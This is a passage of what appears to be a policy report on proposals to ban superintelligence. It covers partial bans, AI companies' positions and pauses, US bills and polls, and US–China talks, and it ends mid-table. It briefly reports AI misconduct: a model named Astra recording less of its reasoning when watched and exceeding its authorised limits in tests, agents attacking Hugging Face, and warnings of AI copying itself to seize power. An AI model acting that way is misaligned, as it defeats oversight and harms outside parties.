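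Timing makes this worse. An early attack would look unprovoked, while a late one might fail because the system was already finished or stored elsewhere. Katzke and Futerman warn that a state might also wrongly convince itself that it could keep a strike limited. A treaty could reduce some of these dangers by defining violations in advance, and the MIRI draft combines such rules with a right to use force. Threats of sabotage may therefore work better to support a treaty than to replace one.

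### A ban by only some states

A partial ban would help most if it included the countries that are ahead in AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China enforced a ban, developers elsewhere would catch up in perhaps a couple of years, compared with six months if the United States acted alone. They expect most other countries to join an agreement led by the United States and China, either for security and access to permitted AI services or under pressure from sanctions.

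A ban is harder to maintain when more states are able to build superintelligence. If each of ten states had an independent 5% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheated would be 40%. With two states, it would be just under 10%. Rendall and colleagues describe a related problem, the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everyone.

A partial ban could even raise the risk. Suppose a careful country would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it built superintelligence first, and a careless one 20%. If they are equally likely to be first, the overall risk is 15%. If only the careful country stops, the risk rises to 20%, although the catastrophe may come later. Stopping would reduce the risk only if people used the extra time well, or if the careless country had been hurrying because of the competition.

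Britain could not gain much time by acting alone. Google DeepMind could move its most advanced research from London to California, where British inspectors would have no authority over it. A small coalition that included Taiwan and the Netherlands would have much more influence, because it could withhold advanced chips and the machines that make them. But Taiwan depends on American support for its defence, so it would be unlikely to withhold chips against Washington's wishes.

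Small coalitions can still change how other countries behave. Hunt mentions Britain's part in the 1997 Ottawa treaty against anti-personnel land mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined, yet the legal trade in these mines almost disappeared. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine because they wanted mines to defend their borders. Members of a superintelligence ban would have a similar reason to leave if they felt directly threatened by a country outside it.

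A treaty can be written to take effect only after named countries have joined, so that its first members are not bound alone. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 listed states. It has never entered into force, because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. A similar clause in a superintelligence treaty would protect careful countries in this way, but it would also let any listed country prevent the ban from starting.

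## Which AI companies would back a ban

Private companies do most of the work that a ban would stop, so their support would make one easier to pass and enforce. As of 4 December 2026, no frontier developer appeared to have called, as a company, for a ban on superintelligence or an unconditional halt to AI development. A news search that day returned ten articles, none of which named a developer that backed a ban. This is limited evidence about a whole industry, but the claim is fairly safe for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, because their leaders all joined the autumn's public argument about slowing down and none is known to have asked for a ban. The claim is much less safe for Safe Superintelligence, the French company Mistral and the Chinese developers, because the search did not cover their own statements.

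Some executives have sounded supportive of a ban, but a remark at a conference is not a commitment. A statement on a company's own website is closer to policy, and a decision to stop a training run is better evidence of the company's position than either.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has used the strongest language. In its post *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control by building it. They asked every frontier developer to promise the same, but also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

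They want all developers to share two rules. The first would limit how far superintelligence could exceed people, even if it were perfectly aligned, and the limit would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Strict regulators could use the second rule much like a conditional ban, because it puts the burden of proof on the company, which Amodei's proposed law might not do. But OpenAI did not specify who would judge the safeguards or what would happen to a developer that went ahead anyway. Altman, in his own post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, called the limits a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

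OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Better models have lower perplexity. If a model gives the three words that actually come next in a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a guess among four equally likely words. For a text of N words, the cube root becomes the Nth root.

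Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is an odd way to limit AI relative to people, because language models already predict text better than people do. No score marks the point at which a model becomes smarter than a person. Developers can also make a model much better at hacking by rewarding successful attempts, which may not improve its predictions of ordinary text. OpenAI would also use other tests, and base the first threshold on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. A strict version of that rule might have held back its own Astra, which wrote down less of its reasoning when watched. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the proposal to an essay of 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted developers to agree on how much monitoring must improve before they cross each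 threshold.

OpenAI rejected a permanent ban in February 2023, when its *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that stopping AGI forever was neither possible nor desirable. In May 2023, its *Governance of superintelligence* suggested that developers might agree to an annual limit on the growth of AI capabilities, with an international agency to inspect the largest projects. That was in some ways more definite than the 2026 proposal, but neither the limit nor the agency exists.

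Anthropic's position is known mostly from the personal website of its chief executive, Amodei, where he also announces company decisions. In September he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in November he rejected a stop outright. Anthropic had called in early June for developers to slow or suspend their work, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*, but if the company did want a suspension then, Amodei no longer does.

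Amodei wants Anthropic to stay in the race because he thinks it can improve how others run it. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", rivals copy a successful company's safety practices, partly because job candidates tell those rivals that they chose Anthropic for its practices. Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Thezvi more bluntly calls it racing to superintelligence to race to the top. The strategy gives Anthropic a reason not to stop alone, since the race would lose a careful competitor, but no reason to oppose a halt that stopped everyone.

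### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has gone furthest towards supporting a pause. According to Hunt, he said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause in AI development if other companies and countries did the same. He is milder when quoted directly from a session with Amodei, where he wanted "a slightly slower pace" than he then expected (Hindustan Times, *Safety vs speed*, 2026). Amodei replied that this "would be better for the world", according to The Business Times' *The lab leaders want to slow down on AI*.

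A treaty is meant to meet the condition Hassabis set. Companies that would each stop only if the others did face the same trust dilemma as rival states. A law that bound them all on the same day would solve this, and Hassabis could support one without asking his company to take a risk alone. His later proposals have been narrower. In July he called for an American standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch, and for a coordinated slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. A review before launch would not have covered the internal test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Hassabis responded to Amodei's September essay by saying "the direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

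Microsoft's leaders make their support depend on the technology rather than on what their rivals do. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote in September that AI was "not worth pursuing" unless it helped humanity and stayed under human control, and he welcomed "deliberate pacing", according to The Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*. The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) reported that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in an interview on 30 November that "if we can’t align it we should not build it". He had earlier told Herrera (*Microsoft AI chief*, 2026) that it was time for the top companies to coordinate on safety, which would mean disclosing to third parties how capable their models were.

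Few people in the industry would publicly defend building AI that nobody could control, so the significance of Suleyman's rule depends on how Microsoft would treat a system whose alignment was uncertain. If Microsoft refused to build such a system, the rule would resemble the October 2025 petition's safety condition. If it stopped only after somebody had shown that alignment was impossible, the rule would have the same weakness as Amodei's promise to stop.

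### Meta and xAI

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is the clearest opponent of a coordinated slowdown. In a July 2025 letter, reprinted in SV Daily's *Zuckerberg Promotes Superintelligence at Meta* (2025), he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta wanted to bring personal superintelligence to everyone. When Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Zuckerberg answered that every company had "the responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe speed, according to the Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) placed him closer to Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can".

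Zuckerberg argues that AI companies have two incentives: people won't use agents that disobey them, and companies are liable for the harm their systems cause. These are good reasons to expect agents that please their users. They do less to protect outsiders such as Hugging Face, which an agent might attack while doing its user's task.

Zuckerberg also wants companies to devote most of their compute to serving people instead of racing towards self-improvement. He said Meta had already made this commitment (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). But committing a share of compute to serving people doesn't limit the total amount used for self-improvement. If Meta used 70% of its compute for products and then doubled its total compute, it could double its research on self-improvement without breaking the commitment.

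Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, sounded much more worried in an essay he posted on X on 22 November. He argued that models are already intelligent enough to surpass people in every field and lack only specialised know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. He relied heavily on the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, reasoning that AI research demands much less intellect than that proof, so AI could soon automate its own development, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). The proof was unverified when he wrote, and AI research depends on experiments, which he listed among the remaining gaps.

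According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, Wang found it hard to imagine people controlling "fully unconstrained" self-improvement, or a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are. He called it lazy to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task is to make it safe. Miotti could agree with all of this, but Wang did not conclude that anyone should stop. He asked the industry to leave its "default path" but did not describe another. Common Dreams reported that Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that the government should intervene. In a second post the next day, Wang cited Meta's safety work, its delay of the Muse model and its part in the voluntary White House accord.

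Elon Musk, who controls xAI, responded to Amodei's September essay by writing "Dario is right". Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Sanders called the support of all three men a start, "but it's not enough", according to Pragya, a reporter for the Indian newspaper Mint. Musk signed the March 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause, then announced xAI four months later.

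### The positions compared

Safe Superintelligence said when it launched in June 2024 that its only product would be a safe superintelligence, so a permanent ban would leave it with nothing to make. Mistral says it wants to make advanced AI widely available. Alibaba's chief executive has announced a path to superintelligence. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, told the news outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his goal was AGI.

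In the table, "none found" applies to companies that the search covered, and "not checked" to the others.

| Company | Stated aim | View of a ban | View of a pause or pacing, and conditions | Who spoke, and when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Powerful AI, built carefully | Rejects stopping AI development | Wants pacing by law; would stop if it thought safe AI impossible | Chief executive, September and November 2026 | Amodei |
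| OpenAI | Smarter AI, including superintelligence within limits | Rejected a permanent stop to AGI; would forgo superintelligence rather than lose control | Wants shared thresholds that bind its rivals too | Company, February 2023 and November 2026 | OpenAI; OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | AGI that benefits society | None found | A pause if other companies and countries join; a slowdown if tests find major risks | Hassabis, January and July 2026 | Hunt; Semafor |
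| Meta | "Personal superintelligence" for everyone | None found | Rejects a coordinated slowdown; each company should set its own pace | Chief executive, July 2025 and September 2026 | SV Daily; Associated Press |
| xAI | To understand the universe | None found | Agrees with Amodei; no conditions given | Musk, September 2026 | TechCentral.ie |
| Microsoft | Superintelligence under human control | None found | Welcomes pacing; would not build what it cannot align | Executives, September and November 2026 | The Free Press Journal; The News International |
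| Safe Superintelligence | A safe superintelligence | Not checked | Not checked | Company, June 2024 | Founding announcement |
| Mistral | Widely available advanced AI | Not checked | Not checked | Company, undated | Its own description |
| Alibaba | Superintelligence | Not checked | Not checked | Chief executive, 2025 | Roussel and colleagues |
| DeepSeek | AGI | Not checked | Not checked | Founder, 2024 | 36Kr |

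### The employees' letter

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their request concerns only AI that builds AI, and they did not call for a ban or a halt.

Amodei signed the letter, according to TechCentral.ie. Neither TechCentral.ie nor the Hindustan Times reports that any company endorsed it. A chief executive's signature is close to a company endorsement, and Amodei took the titles of both his essays from the letter's phrase, but he could sign without committing Anthropic to anything.

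Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have around 5,000 technical staff. If every signatory was one of them, about a fifth of those staff signed. The real share is probably lower, because some signatories may have had other jobs or worked elsewhere. Support for a full ban among employees is harder to measure. Cerón Uribe at OpenAI and Scholz at Google DeepMind have backed the Sanders–Casar bill, but their support doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree.

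### What companies have stopped on their own

OpenAI has interrupted its work more often than its rivals are known to have. In August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. In September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it worked on safety and security, at what it later called "a real competitive cost". Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do in tests.

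Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments (simulated tasks in which a model practises) for several weeks during the summer, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It has since delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, when the model absorbs huge amounts of data, from November to January. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the delay could be extended and that no incident prompted it. The company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, plans to move over 100 more, and has fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

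| Company | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training of its latest models for deployment | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Length not given in its November post |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date reported |
| Anthropic | Riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
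| Meta | Release of Muse | Several months |

Zuckerberg, who opposes a coordinated slowdown, delayed a release for longer than Amodei has so far delayed pretraining. The two delays are hard to compare because a company can keep developing a model it has not released. Anthropic's summer pause was also limited, and the company still finished the unreleased models METR described.

The pauses show that a leading company can stop important work for weeks and survive. But in each case the company chose what to stop, and its managers could decide when to start again, so the pauses don't show that a company would accept a halt that somebody else could prolong.

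Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic removed that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Amodei wrote in a November essay that "we would stop" and made no exception for competitors, but the company's rules include that exception.

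### What they have done about actual bills

Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, a legal research group, thinks people should judge Anthropic by its lobbying. He says it has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams, that draft would have overridden certain state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei proposed almost the opposite a month later, asking for broad powers to block models and freedom for the states to go further. Bullock says the company's defenders consider the draft a mistake, but he doesn't find that explanation plausible.

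Bullock's count leaves out state laws. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The industry had split a year earlier over SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut a model down. OpenAI and Meta opposed it. Anthropic obtained amendments and then wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, and Musk supported it. The governor vetoed the bill. Musk's support for regulation therefore goes beyond the three words he posted on X, but SB 1047 was ordinary safety regulation and would have let every company keep building.

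### Why no company asks for a halt

Companies often point to competition. OpenAI complained in November that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards, and Anthropic has written competition into its scaling policy. Competition explains why no company stops for good by itself, but not why none asks for a law that would stop everyone, since such a law would remove the disadvantage. A company could answer that Congress cannot bind Chinese developers. One could test that answer by asking whether the company would support a halt that China had joined and inspectors could verify. If it said yes, competition would probably be the main obstacle. Hassabis's remark at Davos amounted to a yes, if Hunt reported it accurately.

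A company might refuse even then for financial reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was ahead in the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and was preparing to sell shares on the strength of a possible $30 trillion market. Much of that revenue would presumably have to come from models that nobody has built. A slowdown might protect a leader's position, but a long halt would remove much of the expected revenue that its investors have paid for.

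The evidence that investors are decisive is mixed. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of its 14-day wait and delayed pretraining, according to Parekh, but the reaction to such small measures is weak evidence of how the market would react to a halt. OpenAI rejected a permanent stop in early 2023, and Amodei rejected a halt two months before Anthropic's shares began trading, so a stock listing cannot have created their views, although both companies already had private investors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit. Zuckerberg is the firmest opponent of a slowdown, even though he controls most of the votes at Meta and other shareholders could not remove him for slowing down, but his own fortune is largely in Meta shares.

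Antitrust law is the weakest explanation for why no company has asked Congress for a ban. American courts generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition, and a company can also support a bill on its own. Amodei calls some kinds of coordination "legally challenging", and a private agreement to slow down might break the law, but companies don't need such an agreement to ask for a ban.

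That leaves sincere disagreement. Amodei has argued for years that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, and someone who believes that can reasonably prefer careful building to a halt. Companies also tend to lose employees who stop believing it. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, left the industry in September and accused both of "gambling with our lives". So the leaders of an AI company may all be sincere and still be a poor guide to what informed people think, because few people who wanted a halt would have taken the job or kept it.

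It is hard to tell from outside whether a company keeps building out of sincere belief or self-interest. Internal documents would help, if a court or a congressional committee obtained them. If an executive had written privately that a halt was necessary but would ruin the share price, that would settle the question for that company. Statements from former executives who had sold their shares would also help. If many of them began to call for a halt, money had probably kept them quiet before.

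Bullock suggests a quicker test, which is to write the strong federal bill that Amodei describes and have Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it. Congress could do the same with a bill for a halt that would begin only once China had accepted equivalent limits and inspections. A company that opposed that bill could no longer give its rivals as the reason. It might be protecting its investors, or it might honestly believe that stopping would do more harm than good. Its leaders could make the second explanation easier to believe by naming in advance the test results that would change their minds.

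## Where the United States and China stand

Demis Hassabis said he would support a pause that other companies and countries joined. Only governments can arrange such a pause, and the United States and China matter far more than the rest. Stanford University's *AI Index* counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's known AI supercomputers, and China about 15%.

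Both counts are more than a year old, and Epoch's count covered only a minority of the world's AI computers. Even so, they make it very likely that a ban joined by both countries would cover most frontier work, and that a ban missing either one would leave a leading developer free to continue.

The United States also has an advantage because American companies design most AI chips, even though a Taiwanese company makes them, so Washington can decide which ones China may buy. The best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can get a licence for is the H200, a second-tier model. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few of them while it tried to develop its own, and that he thought its chipmakers were probably many years behind. Bessent was defending American export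 limits, so he had a reason to play down Chinese progress. But Trump said that if America refuses to sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves" (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). Once China can make its own, no limit on its AI will work without Beijing's consent.

### Trump's position

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and he attacked a "globalist scheme to control" the technology, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). By "superintelligence" he meant AI in general. Because he sees AI as a race with one winner, he is unlikely to agree to stop while he believes the United States is ahead.

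His formal policy also leaves little room for a ban. The Standard reported that Executive Order 14409 rejects "overly burdensome" regulation and rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, though it includes some national security measures. Even ordinary regulation like Amodei's proposal, which would let the government block a release, would be hard to reconcile with the order.

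The White House accord of 29 September fits this policy because it relies on company leaders' promise to "self-police", as Tom's Hardware put it. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor might find that a company was ignoring its own safety rules, but nobody could take the company to court for breaking the accord, and the accord doesn't require anyone to stop training a model.

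Trump's language changed somewhat in November. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, he told reporters that the trouble with super intelligence was that "it may be too super" and that he and Xi would agree on "joint guardrails". KJZZ called this a new move for Trump and noted that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would start. *Bessent* (Frudd 2026) quotes him as telling a Fox News correspondent that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

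Under that last condition, Trump could accept a good deal of safety regulation and still have to reject a ban. A law requiring audits or incident reports might cost the industry billions, but a halt to the development of more capable models would probably cost trillions to investors, who have bought shares expecting such models. At the press conference where he announced the guardrails, Trump also repeated that whoever wins the race wins.

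His view of the risk may matter as much as his view of the money. In Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people have to watch, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the race model, a government that thinks the risk is that low has a reason to build even if its rival holds back.

### The ban bill in the new Congress

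Sanders is the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios. His Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. A day after Sanders introduced his bill, Casar formally introduced the House bill, with Yassamin Ansari among the original sponsors. It went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform.

Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then chair both committees, and Ansari already sits on two subcommittees of House Oversight. The Senate committee looks less promising. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat in line to chair it, has her own framework of enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports, according to The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Those measures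 are ordinary regulation, and a chair can keep a bill from reaching a vote by spending the committee's time on another.

The votes are a larger problem. On the morning after the election, Hashim wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. The table uses those early figures and assumes that every Democrat would support a ban, which is far from true.

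| What the sponsors would need | Senate votes | House votes | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple majority | 51 | 218 | None |
| Enough senators to end a filibuster | 60 | 218 | 4 senators |
| Enough to override a veto | 67 | 290 | 11 senators and 29 representatives |

Trump stays in office until January 2029, and if he refused to sign a ban, it would have to meet the requirement in the last row of the table. The Democratic victory therefore makes hearings on a ban likely, but a law is much less likely.

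Hashim is more hopeful about regulation. He expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 with tough safety standards and mandatory approval of the most powerful models. He thinks Trump might sign it, because Trump hates losing and AI companies have become less hostile to rules. He also raises more ambitious possibilities, including strict liability for developers and moratoria on data centers, but does not mention a ban on superintelligence. The National Law Review considers gridlock a real possibility and gives better odds to narrower bipartisan bills, such as the AI Kill Switch Act.

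Democrats will control subpoenas and hearings, which they can use without Trump. House committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. But OpenAI took so long to discover its own agents' attack on Hugging Face that a deadline counted from detection might come too late to help. Subpoenas could be more useful because they could reveal what executives say privately about whether their systems are controllable.

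A treaty would depend on the president even more than a domestic ban would. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says the bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements, work with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. Congress can pass such a clause, but it can't make a president negotiate in earnest. If the president did negotiate a formal treaty, two-thirds of the senators voting would have to approve it.

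Some people who want an agreement with China have not endorsed the ban. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, asked for a deal on "basic inspections and safety standards". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Roll Call quoted both men. Their proposals would still go further than Washington has gone so far. Inspections are the hardest part of a ban to negotiate, and they would be useful for weaker limits too.

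The think tank ITIF (2026) opposes the bill outright. Its president, Daniel Castro, said that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower families' costs, and that banning advances in it would be "a profound mistake". His argument, like Amodei's point about benefits, counts more against the bill's pause than against its ban.

Progressives also want candidates in the next presidential election to treat the ban as a priority, Wu (2026) reports in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*. So far the likely candidates have mostly offered regulation. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan in September to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered officials to speed up a law on independent oversight, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Sanders had just attended a conference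 on AI with Steve Bannon, according to the same report. An alliance like that could bring in a few Republicans, but overriding a veto would require dozens of Republican votes.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls show wide support for controlling AI, but the results depend on what people are asked to support. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked about superintelligence. In April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked about a pause on AI research. In spring 2025 Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. The National Law Review cites an October 2026 survey of registered voters on whether they wanted more regulation, but does not give the exact wording.

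| Policy in the question | Support | Sample | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable | 64% | 2,000 adults | September–October 2025 |
| A pause on AI research | 51%, with 25% opposed | About 2,400 adults | April 2023 |
| Safety rules, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% | About 3,100 adults | April–May 2025 |
| More regulation of AI | 66% | Registered voters, number not given | October 2026 |

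A ban may have polled better than a pause because the pause poll came out before most of the events that now worry people. Another possible reason is that a conditional ban on superintelligence takes away nothing voters already have, while a pause might delay products they expect to use. The phrase "until scientists agree" also makes refusal sound reckless. Small changes in wording matter even within one month. In April 2023, YouGov's polls found 58% to 61% support for a pause, while Rethink Priorities found 51%.

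None of the four questions describes the Sanders–Casar bill, which would ban superintelligence permanently even if scientists agreed that it was safe. Respondents also weren't asked to weigh a ban against the chance that China would go ahead. A pollster could test whether either point changes support by giving similar groups different versions of the question on the same day. Until somebody does, the 64% is fair evidence that Americans want proof of safety first, though it is only weak evidence that they support this bill.

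The election itself adds little evidence about support for a ban. In an NBC News exit poll, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. The question combined the two, so the results don't separate voters afraid of extinction from those angry about electricity bills.

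### What China has said

Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Supporters of a ban could take this as agreement with their main premise. If nobody can control superintelligence, a government that insists on human control should not allow it.

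But Xi did not draw that conclusion. China's Global AI Governance Initiative had already used almost the same phrase in October 2023, in a list of things developers should ensure, alongside explainable systems and accurate data. Chinese companies have kept building more capable models since. So in practice, Beijing has treated human control as a standard for developers to meet, which is closer to Burnham's position than to Sanders's.

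A few Chinese texts deal more directly with loss of control. In September 2024, the national standards committee for cybersecurity published a safety framework that warned of future AI that might acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to seize power from people. The framework is guidance that recommends managing this danger and does not prohibit advanced systems. Six months earlier, a group of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing had proposed a stricter rule, under which no AI system could copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Yao, a Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

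That proposal is close to a ban on fully automated self-improvement. It shows that the idea has serious support among Chinese scientists, but it doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything. Like ControlAI's clause on automated research, it would allow most of what Anthropic does today.

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang hinted at official thinking at Davos in January 2025, when he said that a driver can't press the accelerator with confidence if the brakes are unreliable. Sanders also uses the analogy of a driver, but to argue for stopping before a cliff. China's economic plans fit Ding's version, since the government wants most of the economy to use AI by 2030. China could carry out that plan under a ban on superintelligence if existing models were good enough, but not under a broad restriction on useful AI.

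China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for international rules on AI. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said so on 28 September when a reporter asked whether talks with Washington were enough, though he also welcomed those talks, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In July 2025 China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. China's position fits poorly with the MIRI treaty, which would put the United States and China in charge. Beijing might welcome that power, but it would have to explain to developing countries why it had dropped its demand for a fair share in decisions.

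China's leaders have not published an estimate of the risk from superintelligence, so outsiders cannot tell whether they fear it enough to keep to a ban if cheating looked advantageous. It is also unclear whether they would let American inspectors into Chinese data centers, or stop a Chinese company that was about to overtake its American rivals. China's public statements are hard to interpret because a country that is behind has reasons both to support a halt and to resist one. A halt would keep the leader from getting further ahead, but it might also leave the country permanently in second place.

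### The dialogue agreed in September

The two governments discussed AI at the Beijing summit in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). In September, during trade talks in the United States, they held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led it.

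Trump and Xi then agreed in Washington to create a channel for AI incidents, according to the White House (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*). The White House also said that both sides would use the term "super intelligence" and that their "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet again by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Chinese officials kept calling it a dialogue on AI.

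In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to set up the direct channel and exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both governments had confirmed the next round for 27 November. It remains unclear whether the officials met that day or, if they did, what they covered. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but a summit conversation differs from a working session between people who know how to test a model.

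The Shenzhen meeting also shows how hard it is to tell what the two leaders have agreed to. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into a definition. Trump uses "superintelligence" for all AI, so they may never have discussed AI that exceeds human ability.

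The next day, Bessent said on CNBC that both presidents had also agreed that people should always take part in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The two phrases set different limits. VOA reported that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. China's foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI but no military restrictions, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The article also reports that Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that people must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would extend that promise to more kinds of weapon.

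TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even with perfect monitoring, the agreement would not be a step towards a ban on developing superintelligence. An army could use a superintelligence to plan an entire war and still comply by having a general approve the plan.

Because trade officials run the dialogue, Bessent and He can offer each other something, such as lower tariffs, in return for a concession on AI. But a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt talks about safety. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centers, and two Chinese ministries objected. The presidents met anyway, so the dialogue can evidently survive at least one dispute of this kind.

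### How far each government is from a ban

Trump has plainly rejected a ban for now. China has neither rejected nor proposed one in these exchanges, but that silence should not count as support. The table compares what the two governments have jointly accepted with what MIRI's draft treaty would require.

| Subject | Accepted so far | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
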